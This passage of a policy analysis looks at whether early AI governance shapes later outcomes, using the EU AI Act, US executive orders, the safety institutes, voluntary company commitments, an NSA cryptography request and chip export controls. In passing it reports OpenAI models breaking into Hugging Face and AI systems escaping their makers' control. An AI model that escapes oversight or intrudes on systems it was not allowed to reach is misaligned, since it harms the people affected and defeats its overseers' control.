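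Sinick thought climate change a poor comparison for AI because most of its harm will fall on poor countries and not on the people making policy. Countries worked together to eradicate smallpox, but governments had known the disease for centuries. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders made many bad decisions even though their own lives were at stake. Sinick had looked at the missile crisis only briefly, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from the review.

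The treaties protecting the ozone layer are an encouraging example of early policy shaping later decisions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts but set up a procedure for agreeing on them. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By September 1987 governments had used the procedure to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts, and in 1990 they strengthened it to require a full phase-out.

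Governments might have reached some agreement after the ozone hole was discovered anyway, and only a few companies made CFCs. But the case shows how an early agreement with almost no content can save time later. The financial crisis supports the same point, because no earlier policy had made anyone responsible for some of the risks.

### The EU AI Act

Within AI policy, the EU AI Act is the best test of the argument. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when most voters were not thinking about AI. The proposal regulated AI systems by use, banning a few uses, putting strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and leaving most others alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, although GPT-3 had been available for almost a year.

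Politicians started to fill that gap before ChatGPT came out. France proposed covering general-purpose models in the spring of 2022, according to Kraus, and the European Parliament was debating them by that summer. ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject and led to stronger proposals. In March 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's work suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

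Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* documents the burst of lobbying with which companies responded. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. The busiest month was March, with 67. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, 84 of them with industry. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of passages. In June the Parliament settled on a milder plan that gave the developers of these models some duties but did not treat the models as high-risk by default.

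Late in 2023, France reversed its position and, with Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. The three countries proposed that companies regulate themselves instead. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, had argued that the rules could destroy it. The final talks were private, so companies could bargain out of public view even though the subject was well known.

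The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal did not contain. They must publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce serious risks. Large technology companies did win concessions. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, was premature in concluding before the talks ended that these companies had largely prevented the rules they feared.

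The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its rules due to take effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of those stages through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

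| Part of the Act | In the 2021 proposal? | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Yes | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Yes | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | Yes | August 2027 | August 2028 |

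Most of the rules the Commission wrote in 2021 are therefore late, while the ones politicians added as they learned more started on time. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. National governments were behind too. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, notes that only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

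This seems to count against detailed early rules, but it doesn't show that the EU should have waited. The Act became law more than three years after it was proposed. If the Commission had proposed it in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and it had taken as long to pass, the law would have come into force in the spring of 2026 and its duties for developers would have started a year later. Because a bill already existed, those duties began in August 2025. Britain had no such bill when ChatGPT appeared, and by August 2025 it was still putting off AI legislation.

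Enforcement of the EU AI Act has begun, and in late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security and outside testing and went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Gao reports that it can order a model off the market.

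It is too early to say how much the Act has changed what companies build. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice on reducing risks, according to the European Commission, but some might have taken the same precautions anyway. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The EU AI Office may be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

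### The 2023 executive order

American policy from the same period was easier to undo. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large new AI models tell the government about their training and safety tests. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues had ranked that law among the policy tools the government was unlikely to use, so the order shows how quickly the politics of AI could change.

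Because Biden issued his executive order on AI without Congress, Trump could revoke it without Congress. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

The National AI Initiative Act, passed when AI drew less attention, called for a risk framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework outlasted Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it, but did not call for abolishing it. The framework probably survived partly because it is voluntary, so nobody gains much by attacking it.

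Biden's policies may even have made some later safety work harder. They covered dangerous weapons and computer security alongside bias and misinformation, and according to Kraus, some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". In the model, an early policy can have a negative effect if it associates a neutral subject with one party.

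Federal testing returned anyway. Trump called off the first signing of his June 2026 order because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and then signed a voluntary version. The White House finished the testing framework by early August but kept it secret. In September, leading developers also signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord calls for them to monitor their own models, pay for outside assessments and have the results sent to independent board committees.

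These measures are weaker than the reporting duty that Trump revoked, and they came from an administration that at first dismissed the subject. Biden's order did little to cause that change of mind, but because of it the government already had people who could do the testing.

### The safety institutes

Those people work at an institute that the Biden administration launched inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It got its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

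In April 2026 the government hired a director for the institute and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The institute had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The institute's officials now have to report informally to the White House, which critics fear will make its findings political. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

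But CAISSI still does some of the work it was set up to do. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a part in the White House's scheme for testing models before release. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and ran its 600 questions on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* traces the test to a February 2025 agreement with the institute, so the project outlasted two changes to the institute's name and three of its directors.

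Britain's institute is in a stronger position. It grew out of a task force that the government announced in early 2023 with £100 million, and it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. In February 2025 it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation.

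The British institute that tests AI models depends on companies choosing to hand them over. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share some new models with Britain until American officials had tested them. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British government that one day wants to restrict dangerous models will have experts to advise it, but they may not have had access to the models.

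### Early action followed by complacency

People who run simulations of AI policy had warned that governments might lose interest. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A specialist interviewed the three senior organisers about the patterns they had noticed.

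The game's organisers sometimes saw players take strong action on AI safety early and then turn to other goals. They feared that real governments would do the same after their burst of activity in 2023, and might pay attention again only after a serious accident. Most players also did not notice that their early choices would limit their later ones. The best results came when governments recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on treaties with strict checks. Even then, whether the most advanced AI turned out to be safe usually depended on a dice roll.

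A game can't provide independent evidence for the ideas its designers put into it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote rules under which companies race ahead unless governments act first, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game usually fell behind. The turn to complacency is more interesting because it came from the players. But it happened only "sometimes", the organisers were relying on memory, and the behaviour of a bored player after four hours is weak evidence of how a prime minister would act.

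It did well as a forecast, though. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers that was mostly about reducing risks. Kraus points out that the G7's June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". American attention to risk recovered in 2026. The June order came a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the recovery began without a dramatic accident. But the September accord followed a series of alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control.

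### Does politics change too fast?

A sceptic can still object that politics will have changed by the time the important decisions are made. Stix and Maas doubt that many people hold this objection deeply, and suggest that policy work may stay relevant longer than critics assume. Their best evidence comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed defences against nuclear missiles agreed on a few clear goals and kept in touch with officials and with Soviet scientists. Their ideas prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Greenwood's finding is a reason for caution, since the treaty may have lasted because for much of that time the United States didn't much want what it prohibited.

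The objection matters more the longer an early policy has to last. If governments scrapped a tenth of the surviving early policies each year, about 73% would remain after three years, 35% after ten and 1.5% after forty. Someone in 2013 who expected AGI in the 2050s had good reason to doubt that any particular law would survive until then, but the same rate of repeal is a much smaller problem for someone who expects AGI before 2030.

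How long a policy lasts also depends on what kind it is. Biden's executive order could be revoked by the next president alone. Even delaying the EU AI Act took about eight months, because the Commission had to propose the delay and the Parliament and member states had to agree to it. The two safety institutes lost parts of their original purpose but kept staff who know how to test models. These are only a few cases, and all are too recent to show what would last twenty years.

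Some people in the industry think the relevant period is now much shorter than twenty years. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are roughly right about the date, governments don't have time to spend three years making law, as the EU did, and then wait for the rules to start. They would have to rely largely on the laws and agencies they already have, including an American testing institute with $10 million a year and no permanent director.

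## Does policy have more or less effect when a few companies do most of the work?

Having only a few companies to deal with should make AI policy easier, because a government that has no time to pass a law can still ask each of them to act. But these companies are also rich and know more about their models than any official does, which should make policy harder.

### From universities to companies

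Until 2014, universities released more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did. Then the cost of competing rose. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google spent less than $1,000 on its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on compute for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. In 2023 companies released 51 notable models and universities released 15. In 2025 companies released 87, universities released one, and collaborations between the two produced five more, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two years aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI picks the models by hand and keeps adding old ones to its list, but companies' share has clearly grown.

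AI researchers moved to companies because companies had more chips and paid more. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. The average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, about a third of what an AI researcher could earn at a company like Meta. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% by 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

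How concentrated the industry looks depends on what one counts. The cloud figures in this table are from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

| What is counted | Largest companies | Combined share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | 44% | Stanford HAI |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | Epoch AI |
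| AI compute used, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta | Probably under half | *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* |
| Cloud services sold, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | TelecomTV |

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use, and the same five owners' share has grown from 63% at the start of 2024. Much of their compute runs advertising systems, smaller companies' models and other work that has little to do with frontier AI. OpenAI, for example, used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute.

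OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and in 2025 they were adding compute faster than the rest of the world. If together they used 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Those growth rates probably won't last that long, but they show how quickly the use of compute could become as concentrated as its ownership.

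### What concentration makes easier

When a few companies do most of the work, one rule can cover most of it. A reporting duty on the five largest owners of AI compute would cover 71% of the world's total, including most of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent. A government could therefore regulate a developer directly or through the companies that rent it compute.

Cloud companies would be imperfect inspectors. They know who rents their chips and how much power the chips draw, but they can't easily tell what a customer is computing. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, so these three have reasons not to inspect those developers too closely.

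Large projects are also hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors. But a risky experiment could be a small part of the activity at a known site, since most of OpenAI's research compute goes to work other than final training runs. An inspector would need the company's help to find such an experiment.

The third advantage is that legislators can write rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, exempting students, hospitals and small companies. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses serious, wide-reaching risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such rules are cheap to enforce and hard to attack as a burden on small business.

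Compute thresholds also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would then take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and a developer could match it while staying far below Biden's threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix that, but each reduction would bring in more companies until the rule no longer applied to just a few. California and New York keep a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserve their main duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test spares small companies, but it misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, and it does not stop the compute threshold from going out of date.

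### What concentration makes harder

Grants have lost most of their influence over what the leading developers do. In 2020 Congress ordered a task force to plan shared computing for academics, and the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year for the whole country, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025.

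In many fields, a government can leave product development to companies and pay universities for the basic science. Brookings points out that this division doesn't work well in AI, where the two overlap. The transformer, for example, went from Google's researchers into its products almost at once. So companies now choose many of the basic research questions, and a government that wants different questions answered has to persuade the companies or pay for enough chips for someone else to do the research.

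Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company would try to comply with the EU AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. A developer that withdraws from Europe loses customers. One that moves its research out of the United States still needs chips, and the five companies that own most of them are American, as are some smaller owners such as xAI. The US government could retain some influence over a laboratory that moved to Singapore by regulating the companies that rent it chips.

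The threat works better on a country with only one important developer. Mistral was far smaller than OpenAI, but it was able to help turn France against the EU's rules because losing it would have left France with no similar company.

Officials' dependence on companies for information is the hardest problem to fix. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their biggest models are or how much data they trained them on. Outsiders can still learn something by using a product. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems were biased by race and gender. But outsiders usually need access to the model itself to work out why it behaves as it does, and they need compute to test a remedy. As researchers leave universities,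 regulators also have fewer experts to consult who don't work for the companies they regulate.

| Policy | Effect of concentration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Weaker | Companies spend far more |
| Reporting and testing rules | Stronger | There are few developers to inspect |
| Duties on cloud owners | Stronger | Five companies own most of the compute |
| Informal requests | Stronger, if companies cooperate | Officials can speak to all the leading US developers |
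| Rules that all the large companies oppose | Uncertain | They are easier to enforce but harder to pass |

The last row covers both sides of the argument. Concentration makes a rule easier to apply once it has passed, but it also gives opponents the money and expertise to block it. If the companies disagree, as they did in the 2026 midterms, opponents are less able to block a rule, and the rule is just as easy to apply once passed.

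Informal requests avoid the problem of passing a law, and the United States has made at least two large ones.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following year. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

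The companies made eight commitments. These included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft, and developing ways to mark pictures and sound made by AI. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so it worked like a size threshold. But nobody had the job of checking compliance, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the companies had not settled who would hold them to account.

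In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

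The average company earned 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI earned 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple 4. The seven original signatories averaged 69% of the points, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September.

Companies did best on marking AI-made pictures and sound, with an average of 92%. That figure flatters them, because half of the companies made no such models and got their points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. Security was the worst. Eleven of the 16 companies showed no evidence of protecting their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

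A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information and a sensible security team doesn't describe all its defences. A high score also doesn't prove that the White House changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also advertises the models. OpenAI paid outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company promised to do such things. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well partly because the commitments resembled what they already did.

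The promise to share information with the government is the best candidate for a real effect of policy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point. In August 2024 both agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. This was possible only because the government had set up the institute. But a request from officials was only part of the cause, since Anthropic had already let the British institute test a model.

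President Trump revoked Biden's executive order but left the companies' promises in place. The promises put no burden on him and gave no agency any power he might have wanted to remove.

### The cryptography request

The second request concerned a narrower danger, that AI models could help break encryption. Cryptography protects bank payments, messages and state secrets, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken widely used encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

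Accounts differ on what the government wanted. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a milder request, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the two companies to confine the research to small teams that coordinate closely with it. A British official confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

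In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

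If the NSA mainly wanted fewer people to work on the subject, the companies did not simply refuse, because restricting access gave it part of what it asked for. But they might have restricted access to the findings without any request, because they had their own reasons to be careful. Their systems use the same encryption as everyone else's, and they are now hurrying to replace it by the middle of 2027.

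The government's clearest gain was time. It talked privately with the laboratories from the summer, and the matter stayed secret for months while the government prepared a public warning and instructions for companies. This would have been much harder when cryptography research was scattered among universities. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. The comparison isn't perfect, since professors make their careers by publishing and companies are used to keeping secrets, but that difference is part of what changed when the work moved to companies.

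VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, a few officials have been changing when the most capable models come out, and perhaps whether they do, without a law or a public debate. That would be more policy influence than the 2023 commitments showed. His article doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to judge how much difference the officials made.

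Such an arrangement resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, but the NSA is in an unusually strong negotiating position because it employs experts who can test how well a model breaks codes. An agency negotiating over AI's effects on jobs or elections would not have that advantage.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Officials can ask a company to withhold a model only while the company still controls it. The developer of an *open-weight* model has published its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A government can forbid only companies in its jurisdiction to publish more such models, and most developers of the best ones are Chinese.

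Late in 2026 those models were some months behind the best American ones. On some measures, the gap between the two countries' best models of any kind is small. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, according to Quartz. Scores like these probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because a company can tune its models for familiar tests, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

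Chinese developers have stayed this close with little hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. This is a problem for efforts to control AI through a few rich companies, because reaching the frontier first takes an enormous amount of compute, but following a few months later seems to take much less.

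How much this weakens American policy depends on how the followers keep up. Suppose the United States stopped its leading developers completely, and they were six months ahead. If Chinese developers make progress independently, they would reach the same point in six months. If they rely on the leaders, by studying their published work and training on their models' answers, they might move at half the speed once the leaders stopped, and they would need a year. In general:

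**time until someone else catches up = lead ÷ followers' speed without the leaders**

Nobody has measured the second number well. People who favour slowing down tend to assume it is low, and people who oppose slowing down tend to assume it is high. Either way, a restriction on a few American companies would delay AI development by only months, or perhaps a couple of years, unless China agreed to a similar restriction.

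If the governments of the United States and China agreed on a policy, they could reach the developers of about five-sixths of the notable AI models of 2025. Developers in the United States released 50 of those 95 models, and developers in China released 30. The Chinese government has strong control over its companies, and since 2023 it has required providers of many public AI services to register with it.

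Some policies work almost as well when rivals are free to ignore them. A rule that makes an American company secure its models or test them for dangerous behaviour reduces the risk of an accident or theft there, whatever companies in Hangzhou do. Early testing also gives everyone else a warning. If American models are the first to find a weakness in encryption, banks and governments can start replacing it before other countries' models find the same weakness. Even with advance knowledge, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own encryption, so a lead of a few months leaves little time for organisations that have only just heard the warning.

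## Did the 2022 chip export controls, made before AI was a public issue, affect AI development?

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Fischer and colleagues had listed export controls among the tools the US government was already using on AI. Earlier controls had mostly applied to particular buyers, such as the electronics company Huawei, but the new ones covered all of China. A small group of officials wrote them before ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

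### Who wrote the controls

A history by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which draws on interviews with former officials, traces much of the thinking behind the controls to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. CSET had worked on proposals for chip controls since Donald Trump's first term. Its director, Jason Matheny, and his colleague Tarun Chhabra took White House jobs at the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Chris McGuire, who had directed research for a national commission on AI, joined the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president.

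The team believed that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute and that the gains would compound, so a restriction that made a small difference at first could make a large one later. Cabinet-level officials approved the approach in the summer of 2021, and the team had a first plan by the end of the year. The team kept the work fairly secret so that China would not learn how much it was about to lose.

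Officials then spent most of a year arguing. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC, while the Treasury objected most loudly. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway, and thought it would be easier to bargain with if it still depended on American chips. They thought cutting it off would only encourage it to build its own industry. Chipmakers also lobbied hard, in what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden sided with the NSC. In August 2022 China reacted angrily to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, which gave officials an opportunity to act.

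In public, the government talked mainly about weapons. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department stressed the military uses of China's fast-improving supercomputers. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already described a wider aim. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes him saying in September that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in chips, but officials gave up that aim because enough older chips, wired together, can do the work of newer ones.

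Former officials also told Carnegie that they had wanted to win a race to AGI. They may remember their 2021 motives differently now that AGI is widely discussed, but CSET was already publishing on chips and AI before they took office.

Specialists noticed the controls at once. Nvidia's disclosure of the first restrictions on 1 September set off weeks of criticism, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Yet even some well-informed people did not know where the policy came from. Slesinger, who had spent several years in government, could only guess who wrote the rules in his December 2022 guest essay, *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*. He pictured a small White House team that moved fast and avoided the press. He was largely right, except that the team had needed more than a year to get the policy adopted.

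Nvidia may not have known much either. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the company as caught off guard, which seems to contradict the NSC official's account of fierce lobbying. Perhaps Nvidia knew that controls were coming but not how extensive they would be, or perhaps most of the lobbying came later, when officials were revising the rules.

The chipmakers won a delay and a more gradual rollout but lost the main argument, whereas Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict that they would win. Like the NSA in its later talks about cryptography, the NSC had its own experts. It also didn't need a vote in Congress and could appeal to national security, which officials tend to put ahead of sales. So quiet politics may favour well-informed officials over business when the subject is security.

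### How the controls work

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. Other American companies supply design software and machines that every advanced factory needs.

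The United States can therefore restrict chips that never enter the country. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* lists the main parts of the 2022 rule, which work as follows.

1. A seller needs a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, or a computer that contains one.
2. Many foreign-made goods need a licence too if their makers used American technology. TSMC uses American machines, so it has to comply even when it ships a chip from Taiwan.
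3. Sellers need a licence for a wider range of goods if the buyer will use them in a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory.
4. American citizens and companies need a licence to help China make advanced chips, even if they supply no American parts.

The third and fourth parts matter because a ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy chipmaking machines and make its own chips.

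The limit on chips originally required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which the A100 just met.

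Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its newer H100 chip, calling the slowed version the H800. Slower connections make training somewhat harder, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but each chip could still calculate as fast as the original.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on connection speed. The new rules considered a chip's total performance, its performance per square millimetre (its density), and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The density rule keeps a company from splitting one restricted chip into several small ones. Rhodium Group's *All In* says one apparent aim was to deter companies from designing fast chips for the Chinese market. Nvidia still produced the H20. Its total performance score was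 2,368, about half the old limit, but it had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it good at running finished models.

The United States announced the controls before its allies had agreed to join. This risked letting foreign toolmakers take the business that American ones had to give up, but Rasser and Wolf (2022) argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the timing was right despite some flaws in the rules. Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the other important chipmaking machines, adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

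### Revisions and relaxations

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips, chip-making tools and American help | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits that cover the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
| April to August 2025 | Trump blocks the H20, then allows it for a share of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
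| May 2025 | Trump drops Biden's planned limits on chip exports worldwide | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of the H200, a stronger chip, for a 25% share of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

By July 2026, the January relaxation of the controls had let far fewer chips into China than the government had approved. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the government approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, more than 30% of them for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with links to the Chinese military. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The delay was partly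 due to China, which had only recently begun to allow the purchases.

Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, it sold 80,000 to 100,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those the government had approved.

Neglect also tightened the controls at times. According to The Wire China, specialists left the Commerce Department in 2025 and tens of thousands of licence applications got stuck, which kept chips and tools from Chinese companies even though no one had decided to block them.

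Renting was a bigger gap in the rules, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could apparently pay to use one in Malaysia or Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes how quickly Southeast Asian countries became leading importers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires them for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department maintains that such renting has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised companies that had built a business on it.

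According to the announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule. Four years earlier, the Treasury had been the main opponent of chip controls.

### How far behind is China on compute?

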